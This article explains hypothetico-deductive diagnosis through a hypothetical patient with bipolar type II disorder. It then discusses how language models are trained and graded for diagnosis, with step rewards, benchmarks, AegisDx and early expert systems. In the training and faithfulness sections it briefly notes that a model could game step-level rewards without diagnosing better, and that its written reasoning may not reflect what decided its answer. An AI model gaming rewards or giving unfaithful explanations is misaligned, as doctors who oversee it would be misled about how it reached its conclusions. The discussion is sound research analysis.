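# Hypothetico-deductive reasoning as a standard for AI diagnosis

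## Diagnosis by forming and testing hypotheses

In hypothetico-deductive diagnosis, a doctor proposes a few possible diseases early in a consultation, works out what each predicts about the patient, and tests those predictions with further questions, an examination or laboratory tests. Diseases whose predictions fail are ranked lower or ruled out. This is one of the oldest formal accounts of how doctors think. Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, consider it a fair description of part of that thinking but acknowledge that it leaves much of clinical reasoning unexplained.

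Since 2025, several research groups have also used the method as a standard for AI, training or grading language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text) on the same steps. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models misdiagnose psychiatric patients because they jump from symptom keywords to the name of a disorder, whereas a psychiatrist would summarise the symptoms, list the disorders that could explain them and exclude the alternatives. One could reject this standard and grade only the diagnosis a model reaches, or the probabilities it gives and the tests it orders. Following the method through a single patient makes it easier to see what each standard would require.

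### The steps on one case

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman tells her general practitioner that for two months she has felt low and tired and has gained weight. She lost her job about three weeks before the symptoms began.

The doctor starts with symptom synthesis, which means turning the patient's story and the findings into a short summary of the problem. In this case, the summary might be "two months of low mood, fatigue and weight gain in a previously healthy woman of 34, starting soon after she lost her job". It deliberately leaves out details such as her bad knee and the noisy neighbours. But the choice of what to leave out already shapes the diagnosis. A doctor who omits the weight gain, for example, loses one of the better reasons to suspect a thyroid problem.

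Candidates come next, or really at the same time, since doctors start guessing while they still know very little. The resulting list, usually ranked, is the differential diagnosis. This doctor thinks of four conditions:

- depressive disorder;
- bipolar type II disorder, in which spells of depression alternate with milder highs called hypomanic episodes;
- hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid gland, which slows the body down and can lower mood;
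- adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event that goes beyond what the person can manage.

A doctor can realistically consider about four diseases at once. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (Greengrass, 2026) puts the capacity of human working memory at four or five items. *Not so elementary* (Sooknanan, Seemungal and colleagues, 2019) repeats the old teaching-hospital advice that hoofbeats mean horses more often than zebras, so common diseases should rank first. The exception is must-not-miss diagnoses, dangerous diseases that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. For example, a heart attack belongs on the list for someone with sudden chest pain, whatever its rank.

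The doctor then deduces what each candidate predicts. Hypothyroidism normally causes the pituitary gland to release more thyroid-stimulating hormone, which a blood test can detect. The predictions for the three psychiatric candidates come from the diagnostic requirements in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases. *6A70 Single episode depressive disorder*, a copy of the WHO text on the coding site Find-A-Code, describes a depressive episode as at least two weeks of depressed mood or lost interest, most of the day and nearly every day, with other symptoms such as guilt, poor concentration, fatigue or a change in appetite. *Bipolar type II disorder*, from Rouen University Hospital's medical catalogue CISMeF, lists the requirements as at least one depressive episode and at least one hypomanic episode. A hypomanic episode is several days or more of raised or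 irritable mood with increased energy, which differs from the person's usual behaviour but is too mild to impair functioning markedly. CISMeF's *Adjustment disorder* describes a condition that usually begins within a month of an identifiable stressor and involves preoccupation with it.

| Candidate | Thyroid blood test | Past hypomanic episode | Tie to the job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder | normal | never | possible, not required |
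| Bipolar type II disorder | normal | at least one | possible, not required |
| Hypothyroidism | abnormal | no prediction | coincidence |
| Adjustment disorder | normal | no prediction | close in time, and constantly on her mind |

The table also shows how to choose a question or test. Asking whether she feels tired in the mornings is nearly useless, because the expected answer is yes under all four candidates. A good question has different expected answers under different candidates. The thyroid test separates hypothyroidism from the other three, and a question about past highs separates depressive disorder from bipolar type II. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* describes how information theory, the mathematics of how much an observation reduces uncertainty, can measure which question would do most to challenge or confirm a hypothesis. A candidate deserves some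 trust once it has survived several such challenges, but it never had much support if a single finding is enough to rule it out. Cost and risk also matter, but both are low for a blood sample and a question, so the doctor uses both.

The thyroid test comes back normal, and hypothyroidism falls to the bottom of the list. The doctor then asks whether she has ever had several days of far more energy than usual and little need for sleep. She says that at 27 she spent ten days sleeping four hours a night, talking so fast that colleagues remarked on it, and planning a furniture business that she dropped the following month. She kept going to work throughout. This was plausibly a hypomanic episode, which removes depressive disorder from the list. Her present symptoms amount to a depressive episode, since she has been low most of the day, nearly every day, with guilt and poor concentration. The doctor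 also removes adjustment disorder, because ICD-11 reserves it for symptoms that another disorder does not explain better. Bipolar type II disorder, which may well have started near the bottom of the list, is now at the top.

The method doesn't specify when to stop. A doctor can reasonably stop when one candidate diagnosis accounts for the whole summary, the others are no longer plausible, and no practical question would change what the doctor does next. Settling on a diagnosis before testing the reasonable alternatives is called premature closure. In this case, a doctor could easily have made that mistake by noting the patient's normal thyroid, low mood and recent job loss and prescribing an antidepressant.

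A case reported by Sooknanan and colleagues shows how tempting it can be to stop looking early. A 42-year-old man had pain in the upper abdomen and sudden breathlessness. His doctors considered pancreatitis, pneumonia, a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Blood tests and a heart tracing counted against pancreatitis and heart attack, and a scan showed a clot. He was improving, so they could have stopped there, but the scan also showed hazy shadowing that a clot does not usually cause, and obesity was the only risk factor for clots they could find. They kept looking and found sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, which they judged to be the cause of the clot. A literature search found only six published cases of that combination.

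### Exclusion by evidence and exclusion by criteria

The woman's doctor ruled out hypothyroidism and depressive disorder in quite different ways, though doctors would probably write "excluded" for both in a case note.

Hypothyroidism came off the list because the normal test result made it very unlikely, but it was still possible. Laboratories can mix up samples, and some food supplements interfere with the assay. In a rare form of the disease, the fault lies in the pituitary, and the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone can look normal although the thyroid is barely working. If the patient later developed a slow pulse and an intolerance of cold, a good doctor would move hypothyroidism back up the list and test again.

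The patient is plainly depressed, but a rule in ICD-11 excludes depressive disorder. According to CISMeF's *Depressive disorders*, which reproduces the rule, anyone who has ever had a manic, mixed or hypomanic episode should not receive the diagnosis, however severe the depressive symptoms are, because such an episode indicates bipolar disorder. *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* explains that depressive, manic, mixed and hypomanic episodes have no codes of their own, and that the diagnosis depends on the pattern they form over a patient's life. Two women with identical symptoms this month can therefore have different disorders because one of them had ten days of mania or hypomania seven years ago. The diagnosis affects treatment, since doctors are wary of treating bipolar depression with antidepressants alone.

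Such a rule is a careful convention, not a discovery like the finding that a failing thyroid raises a hormone. Hundreds of experts and thousands of clinicians helped develop and test the requirements, according to the Pan American Health Organization's overview, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*.

Exclusion by criteria is the firmer of the two in one sense, because the conclusion follows if the episode occurred. But the doctor still has to weigh the evidence on whether it did. The patient is recalling her late twenties, and ten exhilarated days then might have been hypomania, the effect of a stimulant, or falling in love. ICD-11 does not draw the line very sharply either. Its diagnoses of mood disorders remain categorical, but *Affective disorders*, a review of the changes since the previous edition, finds that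 it relies less on counting symptoms and more on clinical assessment of severity and impairment. In their part of *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the psychiatrists Michael Berk and Eduard Vieta write that ICD-11 lets the clinician "pattern-fit the diagnosis", whereas DSM-5, the American manual, still requires a set number of symptoms for each diagnosis.

A diagnostician can also apply a rule correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis because a fact is missing. Raharjanti and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who fails to bring out the depressive symptoms of a patient with psychosis and so "correctly" diagnoses schizophrenia, when the patient has schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychotic and mood symptoms. The general practitioner who never asks about past highs makes the same kind of mistake.

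Graders need to check the two kinds of exclusion differently. They can compare an exclusion by criteria with the text of the rule and the facts in the record, and mark it right or wrong. For an exclusion by evidence, they have to judge how unlikely the disease had become and whether that was unlikely enough to stop testing for it. Exclusion by criteria is clearest in psychiatry, which has few laboratory tests and many written criteria. A system that does well there may not do as well in other settings, such as an emergency department, where most exclusions are by evidence.

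### What is deductive about it

Less than the name suggests. Sooknanan and colleagues divide the reasoning into three parts, and only one of them is deduction.

Proposing a candidate diagnosis is abduction, or inference to a possible explanation. The doctor sees fatigue and weight gain, knows that hypothyroidism would produce both, and infers that the patient may have it. The inference could be wrong, because depression can also produce both. A doctor who treats it as a deduction commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if A then B; B; therefore A). Sooknanan and colleagues illustrate a related error with a wheezing patient. From the rule that everyone who wheezes has asthma, it follows that this patient has asthma. The argument is valid, but its conclusion may be wrong because the rule is false, since bronchitis and heart failure also cause wheezing.

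The doctor uses deduction to derive predictions from a hypothesis. If the patient has hypothyroidism, her thyroid-stimulating hormone should be raised, so the doctor measures it. Comparing the result with the prediction is a form of induction, reasoning from evidence to a conclusion that is likely but not certain. If the result matches the prediction, Sooknanan and colleagues call the hypothesis "supported but not confirmed", because a rival hypothesis might have predicted the same result. If it does not match, they say the doctor should reject the hypothesis.

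That last step is too quick for most of medicine. The argument "if A then B; not B; therefore not A" is valid, but a doctor never has a premise as simple as "if A then B". A more accurate premise is that if she has hypothyroidism, and it is the usual form, and the laboratory handled the sample properly, then the hormone will be raised. A normal result shows that at least one of those conditions is false, but not which one. Usually the most likely to be false is that she has the disease, which is why the test is worth doing. Many people with a disease also lack one of its typical symptoms, so the more common a symptom is in a disease, the more strongly its absence counts against that disease. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much.

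The method can only exclude diseases that somebody proposed. Sooknanan and colleagues' main reservation is that the doctor cannot know that the list was complete, and so cannot reach certainty by ruling out the diseases on it. Pregnancy, sleep apnoea and a new medicine can each cause fatigue and weight gain, but none of them was among the four candidates. A patient can also have more than one disease. If a woman has both an underactive thyroid and a mood disorder, finding one gives the doctor little information about the other.

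The name comes from the philosophy of science, where the hypothetico-deductive method is a proposed account of how research proceeds. On this account, researchers conjecture an explanation, deduce something observable from it, and, before knowing the outcome, look for results that would contradict it. Karl Popper set out the strictest version in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in English in 1959. He held that a failed prediction can refute a theory, but successful ones never prove it. Carl Hempel added that many hypotheses are about probabilities, so a single observation can neither establish nor refute them. Other philosophers raised a problem that applies to the thyroid test: a prediction always depends on background assumptions, and a determined scientist can save almost any theory by blaming one of them. Popper accepted this and answered that scientists should refuse to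 save theories this way.

The label "hypothetico-deductive" reached medicine in the 1970s, when researchers had physicians and students think aloud while questioning standardized patients, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. *Constructivism*, an essay on medical teaching, expresses the hope that readers will see diagnosis as identical to the scientific method. That seems overstated, because a doctor mostly picks from known diseases, has one patient to test them on, and often has to begin treatment before the testing is over.

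### Recognising a case without testing it

Much diagnosis skips these steps, or seems to. In pattern recognition, a doctor reaches a diagnosis because the case resembles known ones, without deliberately testing alternatives. For example, a doctor who sees a confused and forgetful elderly man thinks of dementia at once. Pattern recognition is fast and often right when the presentation is typical, but less reliable when it is unusual or when two diseases look alike.

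According to one theory, the doctor matches the patient against an illness script, a stored picture of a typical case. Raharjanti and colleagues divide the script into three parts: the enabling conditions that make the disease likely in a person, the fault in the body, and the consequences that the doctor sees. For hypothyroidism, these might be a family history of thyroid disease, a gland that makes too little hormone, and tiredness and sensitivity to cold. Novices rely on the fault, which they know from lectures, while experienced doctors use the other two parts more and sort relevant details from irrelevant ones sooner.

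Dual-process theory, which medicine borrowed from psychology, divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast, automatic and based on experience; Type 2 is slow, deliberate and relies heavily on working memory. Writers usually class pattern recognition as Type 1 and hypothesis testing as Type 2, but they disagree about how the two connect. In Croskerry's account, as Raharjanti and colleagues report it, Type 2 thinking starts when no pattern comes to mind, whereas Pelaccia holds that it always follows Type 1, to check what Type 1 has produced. If Pelaccia is right, pattern recognition supplies the hypotheses that the hypothetico-deductive method tests, so the two hardly compete. Many mental processes also don't fit either type well, and some psychologists prefer a continuum from intuition to analysis.

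### How a language model is trained and graded for diagnosis

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it picks up a great deal of medical knowledge in the process. Developers can then train it further for diagnosis, and the work of Sun and colleagues shows the two usual techniques.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the output its developers want. Sun and colleagues used patient cases with the reasoning written out in three stages: assigning the symptoms to a broad ICD-11 category, listing candidate disorders within it, and comparing the candidates against their criteria to choose one. The model learns to produce text that follows the same stages for new cases.

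Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model writes several attempts at the same case, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. Everything turns on the score. A reward for the outcome alone would give one point for the right diagnosis and nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues add up three rewards, one for each stage:

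R = α₁·R_category + α₂·R_hypotheses + α₃·R_diagnosis

The category and the final diagnosis each score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The list of candidates scores 1 if the correct disorder is first, 0.75 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.25 if fourth, and 0 if it is lower or missing. The weights α set how much each stage counts. Over five passes through the training cases, the researchers shifted weight from the category to the later stages.

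Suppose a model trained this way reads the record of the 34-year-old woman. It correctly chooses mood disorders. It then lists depressive disorder first and bipolar type II second, and settles on depressive disorder. It gets the whole category reward, three quarters of the reward for its list, and nothing for the diagnosis. An outcome reward would have given it nothing. The appeal of rewarding the steps is that the model can still learn from an attempt that went wrong only at the end. However, all three rewards depend only on labels, not on whether the model dropped a candidate for a good reason, so an attempt that names bipolar type II by a lucky guess scores the same as one in which the model noticed the hypomanic episode.

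Graders, too, can score only the outcome, meaning the diagnosis or its consequences, or score the process, meaning the steps towards it. Most testing uses a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. Sun and colleagues built one from 712 hospital records covering 76 disorders in 16 categories. Two senior psychiatrists independently labelled each record under ICD-11, and a program counts how often a model picks the right category, the right disorder, and both together. This benchmark grades outcomes, even though the training rewarded steps. To grade the process, the researchers asked 12 medical experts, who did not know which model had written what, to rate the reasoning for logical rigour, strength of evidence, completeness and the adequacy of its differential diagnosis.

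A benchmark of this kind tests only part of the method. The records already contain the history, the examination and the test results, so the model never has to decide to ask about past highs or order a thyroid test. It picks from a list of mental disorders that does not include hypothyroidism. ICD-11 classifies adjustment disorder as a stress-related condition, so in the three-stage scheme, choosing mood disorders would rule it out before the model compared any criteria. The researchers also excluded patients with more than one disorder, which makes scoring straightforward but the cases simpler than many that a psychiatrist sees.

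In an ablation, researchers remove one component, train or run the system again, and compare the scores to find out what that component contributed. Sun and colleagues did this for the written-out reasoning stages and for the reinforcement learning.

Reading a model's reasoning is a more direct way to study its steps. Most current models write an explanation, often called a chain of thought, before or with their answer, and the 12 experts rated these explanations. But an explanation may not reflect what determined the answer. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which it does. A model might write that it dropped depressive disorder because of the ten days at 27, but it might have given the same diagnosis even if the record had never mentioned them.

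## The case for holding machines to these steps

Some researchers want an AI system to summarise the case, list possible diagnoses and exclude those that don't fit, because they think this will lead to the right diagnosis. They expect a system that jumps to an answer to make predictable mistakes with rare but dangerous diseases and with disorders that closely resemble each other. They also argue that the steps give developers more to train on and doctors something to check. Several groups built systems on this view in 2026, though the idea goes back to the 1960s.

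### Unlikely but dangerous diseases

Few people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have a torn aorta, so a system that names only the most likely cause can score well on average and still occasionally send home a patient who needed surgery that night. A list of possible diagnoses can also include unlikely ones that are dangerous to miss.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test environment built from real emergency encounters, includes this requirement in its instructions to the AI. The system plays an emergency physician who starts with the triage notes, and every further piece of information costs money and takes time. Before discharging anyone, it must rule out heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It can give "non-cardiac chest pain" as a final answer only after ruling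 these out. The instructions discourage ordering every test and recommend the cheapest one that best separates the leading candidates.

Knowing when it is safe to rule out a disease is harder than listing it as a possibility. *VeriDx* (2026) describes a checking program that is, in effect, a mechanical test for premature closure. The program compares each disease a model proposes with a stored profile of that disease, looking for findings the model ignored, look-alike diseases it left unresolved and critical tests that nobody has done. It marks each item as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and it can hold back the final diagnosis while important items remain unresolved. It may remove a disease only when there is explicit evidence against it. If the record of a breathless man contains no scan, the program keeps a clot in the lung as an open possibility, whereas a careless reader might count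 the missing scan as evidence against it. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system with a similar component, which lists the information still needed to confirm or rule out each of the top three candidates and flags any gap that could hide a serious disease.

These checks, like the method itself, miss any disease that nobody proposed or wrote a profile for. They also encourage more testing, which has costs and complications. Defenders of the steps would accept both points and reply that doctors face the same limits.

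### Disorders that look alike

The 34-year-old woman's symptoms over the past two months fit depressive disorder and the depressed phase of bipolar type II disorder about equally well. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose depressive disorder from "low mood, fatigue, guilt". It will be right for most patients with those words in their record, because depressive disorder is more common. It will also be wrong for nearly every patient with bipolar type II who arrives depressed, but these errors will barely lower its average accuracy. Sun and colleagues call the gap between this shortcut and a psychiatrist's method "paradigm misalignment".

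The woman's ten days at 27 settled her case, and a doctor who has both disorders in mind has a reason to ask about such days. But a model doesn't need to list possible diagnoses to use a fact already in the record. In principle, it could learn to give the old episode its proper weight and reach the right answer directly. The argument for these steps is much stronger when the decisive fact is missing from the record and someone has to think to ask for it.

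When the fact is in the record, researchers can test whether a model used it. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system in which several copies of a model act as specialists. They alter selected findings in a case and compare the diagnoses for the original and edited versions. If the diagnosis stayed at bipolar type II after they deleted the ten days, it did not depend on that detail. The specialists use these results to challenge each other's conclusions. In the paper's evaluation, the resulting explanations had fewer factual errors and were more coherent than those of a model that only reasoned step by step.

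### Partial credit in training

The training argument is clearest for a case that a model keeps getting wrong. If the model makes four attempts at the woman's record during reinforcement learning and misses the diagnosis every time, a reward based only on the outcome gives every attempt a score of 0. No attempt beats the average, so the model learns nothing from this patient.

If the steps are scored as well, with equal weights of one, the first attempt earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for choosing mood disorders and listing bipolar type II second. A second attempt chooses mood disorders but leaves bipolar type II off its list, and earns 1. The other two choose the wrong category and earn nothing. The average is about 0.69, so training favours the first attempt strongly and the second slightly. The model moves towards considering bipolar disorder even though it has not yet diagnosed it.

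Scoring each step gives a model extra training signal, which should matter most for difficult cases, where right answers are rare. But this depends on good labels for the steps, and a model can learn to earn more points on the early steps without getting better at the final diagnosis. Experiments are needed to find out whether the extra signal leads to better diagnoses.

### Early programs that tested hypotheses

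According to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), Gorry and Barnett introduced the hypothetico-deductive approach to automated diagnosis in 1968, calling it "sequential diagnosis". Other researchers in the 1960s tried flow charts, Boolean algebra and pattern matching, but Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) judged in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that these techniques had little or no practical value except in extremely narrow fields. Most observers concluded that a program would have to imitate experts, so in the early 1970s researchers began to study how experienced clinicians solve problems.

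One result was the Present Illness Program, named after the part of a consultation in which the doctor takes the history of the current complaint. Gorry had set out the underlying idea in a research proposal, which described how a clinician confirms one hypothesis by matching it to the patient and then rejects its competitors. A pattern of signs may virtually rule out a competitor, or the clinician may only be able to compare how likely the two hypotheses are. When neither works, the clinician has to act with more than one hypothesis still open.

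Pauker, Gorry and colleagues (1976), in *Towards the Simulation of Clinical Cognition*, turned this into a program that held a profile of each disease and questioned patients with oedema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explain that programs of this type attached numbers to each finding for how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it should raise suspicion of the disease, and how important it is clinically. The first two can differ greatly. Most people with an underactive thyroid are tired, for example, but tiredness alone should hardly make a doctor suspect the thyroid. A highly suggestive finding led the program to consider a disease early in the interview, and the program then asked about other findings in that disease's profile and revised its scores. The developers compared its questioning with their own and kept revising the program until the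 two were similar.

The program had two weaknesses that matter for any system of this kind. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that it treated diseases as competing explanations for all the findings unless its developers had linked them. For a patient with two diseases, it therefore tended to offer several alternative diagnoses without indicating that a combination would fit better. It also had no principled rule for when to stop.

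NEOMYCIN grew out of William Clancey's attempt to tutor medical students using MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. MYCIN advised on serious infections by chaining together several hundred if-then rules, but Clancey found that these rules did not contain what a student needed to learn. The program worked down from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to the organism. At each level it considered the possibilities in the order its developers had entered the rules, so it might ask about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then alcohol. It also relied on the doctor to suspect meningitis in the first place. Clancey (1986) wrote in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that "the very idea of a hypothesis is foreign to MYCIN."

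In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) describe rebuilding MYCIN around a changing differential diagnosis. They added diseases that doctors might confuse with meningitis, and trigger rules that put a disease on the differential as soon as a suggestive finding appeared. They also wrote the diagnostic strategy as separate rules that mention no disease. Under one of these rules, if two candidates differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them.

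The sample patient, Mike, is a four-year-old boy with double vision. The program adds meningitis to its list and asks how long he has had abnormal neurological signs. The answer is 13 days, so it replaces meningitis with chronic meningitis. Double vision can also mean raised pressure in the skull, so it adds a mass in the brain, which it later divides into possibilities such as an abscess. It then compares the abscess with chronic meningitis. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess sits in one place, so the program asks whether Mike's signs point to one part of the brain, and they do not. Next it looks for causes of chronic meningitis and finds that he has a risk factor for tuberculosis and also has leukaemia, which makes a fungal infection more plausible.

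In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN asked fewer questions than MYCIN and got comparable results. This is some evidence that the strategy saves effort, but not that it improves accuracy. Clancey and Letsinger also acknowledged that they did not yet understand how urgency, cost and human values enter into diagnosis, and these factors do much to determine which diagnoses must not be missed.

Clancey later separated the diagnostic procedure from the medical knowledge to make a general framework called HERACLES, and began building tutoring programs on it. Neither NEOMYCIN nor the Present Illness Program became a working consultant. By 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits could find few programs, if any, that actively advised physicians. The programs that matched patients to profiles could not handle unusual presentations, diseases that change over time, or the effects of earlier treatment. Rule-based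 programs needed too many rules to cover a field as broad as internal medicine, and the rules interfered with each other. Szolovits and Pauker thought the greatest limitation might be that programs had too little access to clinical data, because doctors had to type in each patient's details by hand.

Supporters of the steps can fairly say that these programs failed because they lacked knowledge and data, and that a language model now supplies the knowledge and can read the data from ordinary notes. But one old difficulty remains for a program that excludes diseases one at a time. In Szolovits and Pauker's example, a patient has one disease that raises the level of an ion in the blood and another that lowers it. The test can come back normal, and the program would wrongly exclude both.

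### AegisDx

The fullest modern version of the argument comes from Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues (2026), in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis*. They criticise current systems for treating diagnosis as a single prediction, with no safeguard against missing a dangerous alternative and no rigorous check on the reasoning. Their system, AegisDx, divides the work among specialised components built on language models. Each component has a role fixed by a "contract" and passes its results to others in a set structure instead of free text. Some connect to sources of medical evidence. Together they produce a broad differential diagnosis, screen explicitly for must-not-miss conditions, verify the reasoning against retrieved evidence and set out possible next steps for the doctor, with checks called verification gates built into the sequence.

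Ma and colleagues ran AegisDx on published case reports from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), then on cases from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and finally on 43 real emergency department notes from the Yale New Haven Health System. On the *JAMA* and *NEJM* reports, they compared AegisDx with GPT-oss-120B working alone. GPT-oss-120B is an openly available OpenAI model that AegisDx also used in its components. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three listed.

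| Test | AegisDx | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* cases, top-3 accuracy | 59.9% | 52.1%, model alone |
| *NEJM* cases, top-3 accuracy | 62.7% | 51.4%, model alone |
| *Annals* emergency cases, top-3 accuracy | 85.7% | 68.6%, model alone |
| *Annals* emergency cases, at least one must-not-miss diagnosis in the top three | 78.0% | 52.0%, model alone |
| Yale notes, physicians' safety rating out of 5 | 4.55 | 4.31, GPT-5 |

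The improvements are large on the emergency cases and respectable elsewhere. Because the underlying model was the same, they come from the system around it. But Ma and colleagues added several things at once, and the comparisons in the table don't separate their effects. Retrieved evidence may have supplied facts the model lacked. Verification had the model recheck its answer, which might help whatever the method of reasoning. The screening step prompted it to look for dangerous diseases, and the hypothesis steps made it consider alternatives. An ablation that kept retrieval and verification but removed the hypothesis steps would show how much those steps contributed. Comparing AegisDx with the plain model given the same amount of computation would also help.

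The must-not-miss result needs the most careful interpretation. Physicians agreed on a set of dangerous conditions for each case, and the system succeeded if at least one of them appeared in its top three. A system built to screen for such conditions should list more of them, so the rise from 52.0% to 78.0% shows that the screening works as intended. A one-sentence instruction to consider dangerous causes might have closed much of the gap for the plain model. The measure also doesn't count false alarms or other dangerous conditions that the system left out. But the list has only three places, and if AegisDx had filled them with alarming but wrong guesses, its accuracy on the *Annals* cases should have fallen. Instead, it rose by 17 percentage points.

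The Yale comparison is the closest to practice. Physicians rated the outputs without knowing which system had produced them, and the difference in ratings is very unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.0002). But the difference is only about a quarter of a point, and GPT-5 was nearly a year old when the paper appeared. Physicians rating safety presumably look for dangerous diseases that the system has considered and ruled out, and AegisDx is designed to list them. Its higher rating may therefore reflect the fact that it lists these diseases, as well as what it got right.

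Together, these results are good evidence that a carefully structured system can get better diagnostic lists from a given model, but much weaker evidence that the improvement comes from forming and testing hypotheses.

### Reasoning that a doctor can check

A doctor who is given only the diagnosis "bipolar type II disorder" can either trust it or start again. If the system adds that it dropped depressive disorder because of ten days at age 27, the doctor can check the record, ask the patient about those days and perhaps overrule the answer. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought physicians could not reasonably rely on a program that could not explain itself, since "a program, like any consultant, must justify its conclusions". This argument assumes that the written reasons are the ones that determined the answer, and that doctors who see them catch more mistakes. Researchers have tested both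 assumptions.

In the United States, the argument also has some legal weight. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law enacted in December 2016, exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it describes how the agency currently reads the law. Software has to meet four criteria:

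- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to review independently the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

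Under the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers disclose what information the software uses, how they built and validated it, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. It also wants the doctor to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient. One of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA is more permissive about software that gives a doctor a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Such software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that it meets the other conditions and that the doctor reviews and finalises the result.

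A system that gives only a label would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, but the law doesn't require hypothetico-deductive reasoning. A calculator that displays its inputs, its formula and the studies behind it could qualify without listing a rival disease. Nobody can inspect a language model's logic in the same way, and its written reasoning is the most obvious thing to show a doctor, which makes the steps attractive to developers. However, if the written reasoning did not determine the answer, the doctor would not be reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

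Emergencies are a bigger obstacle. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its examples of regulated devices include software that analyses patient information to detect stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood results to identify a possible heart attack. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved the limit on time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth that year but still did not define "time-critical".

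A tool that screens for must-not-miss diagnoses in an emergency department could easily fall on the wrong side of that line. Its developer could still sell it, but would have to meet FDA's requirements for devices. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, draws a similar line. It recommends language models for widening a differential diagnosis when a doctor feels stuck, but advises against using them in time-sensitive emergencies, when doctors should consult peer-reviewed resources instead. A doctor with a few minutes to decide whether a patient's aorta is tearing has the most to gain from a reminder to consider that diagnosis, but very little time to check the model's reasoning.

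## The case for judging machines only by their diagnoses

Supporters of outcome grading argue that patients need the right diagnosis, early enough to act on and at an acceptable cost, and that the steps towards it matter only if they make that more likely. A patient whose aorta is tearing, for example, benefits if someone finds the tear in time, whatever reasoning led to it.

More researchers follow this view than argue for it. Two prominent experiments on AI diagnosis, one by a group centred at Harvard and Stanford and one by Microsoft, score their systems mainly on the diagnoses they reach, but neither group claims that the reasoning steps are unimportant. The general argument for the view comes from outside medicine, in a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

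### Which outcomes to count

A grader who looks only at diagnoses can still penalize a system that does well on average but misses rare, dangerous diseases, a failure that worries defenders of the hypothetico-deductive steps. The grader can count the patients with heart attacks whom the system would have sent home, and weight each of them far more heavily than a missed sprain. Disorders that look alike are no harder to handle. A grader who reports the results for bipolar type II separately will notice if a model always chooses depressive disorder, without reading any of its reasoning.

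The practical difficulty is finding enough cases. Sun and colleagues' psychiatric benchmark has only about nine records per disorder. If a model gets six out of nine right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93% (the 95% confidence interval). Scoring the steps separately, as one 2026 benchmark does, gets more information from each record. Grading only the diagnosis requires many more patients, all with confirmed diagnoses, and confirming a diagnosis can take a biopsy or months of waiting.

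### Steps that suit a human memory

Some of a doctor's steps look like ways of coping with human limits. A short list of candidate diagnoses suits a small working memory, and someone who could keep forty diseases in mind would have little reason to stop at four. The summary is also partly there so that the doctor doesn't have to remember the patient's whole story. A language model can take in a whole record at once and doesn't get tired over a day of seeing patients.

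Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about knowledge in the Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so health systems divide the work between generalists and specialists, whereas a language model has much of the generalist's range and the specialist's depth. Nori and colleagues use this to explain why their system outscored doctors. They don't argue that it should reason differently from doctors, but that is a natural next step, because a model trained to work within limits it doesn't have might perform worse than if it had found its own method. Research on doctors also gives some reason to doubt that the hypothetico-deductive steps are what makes a good diagnostician, since experts and novices seem to follow much the same process.

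The argument from human limits is a strong objection to requiring a short summary or a list of four possible diagnoses, but a weak one to choosing tests by what they could rule out. A thyroid test costs money whoever orders it, and even for a diagnostician with unlimited memory, it is worth ordering only if the result could change which disease looks most likely.

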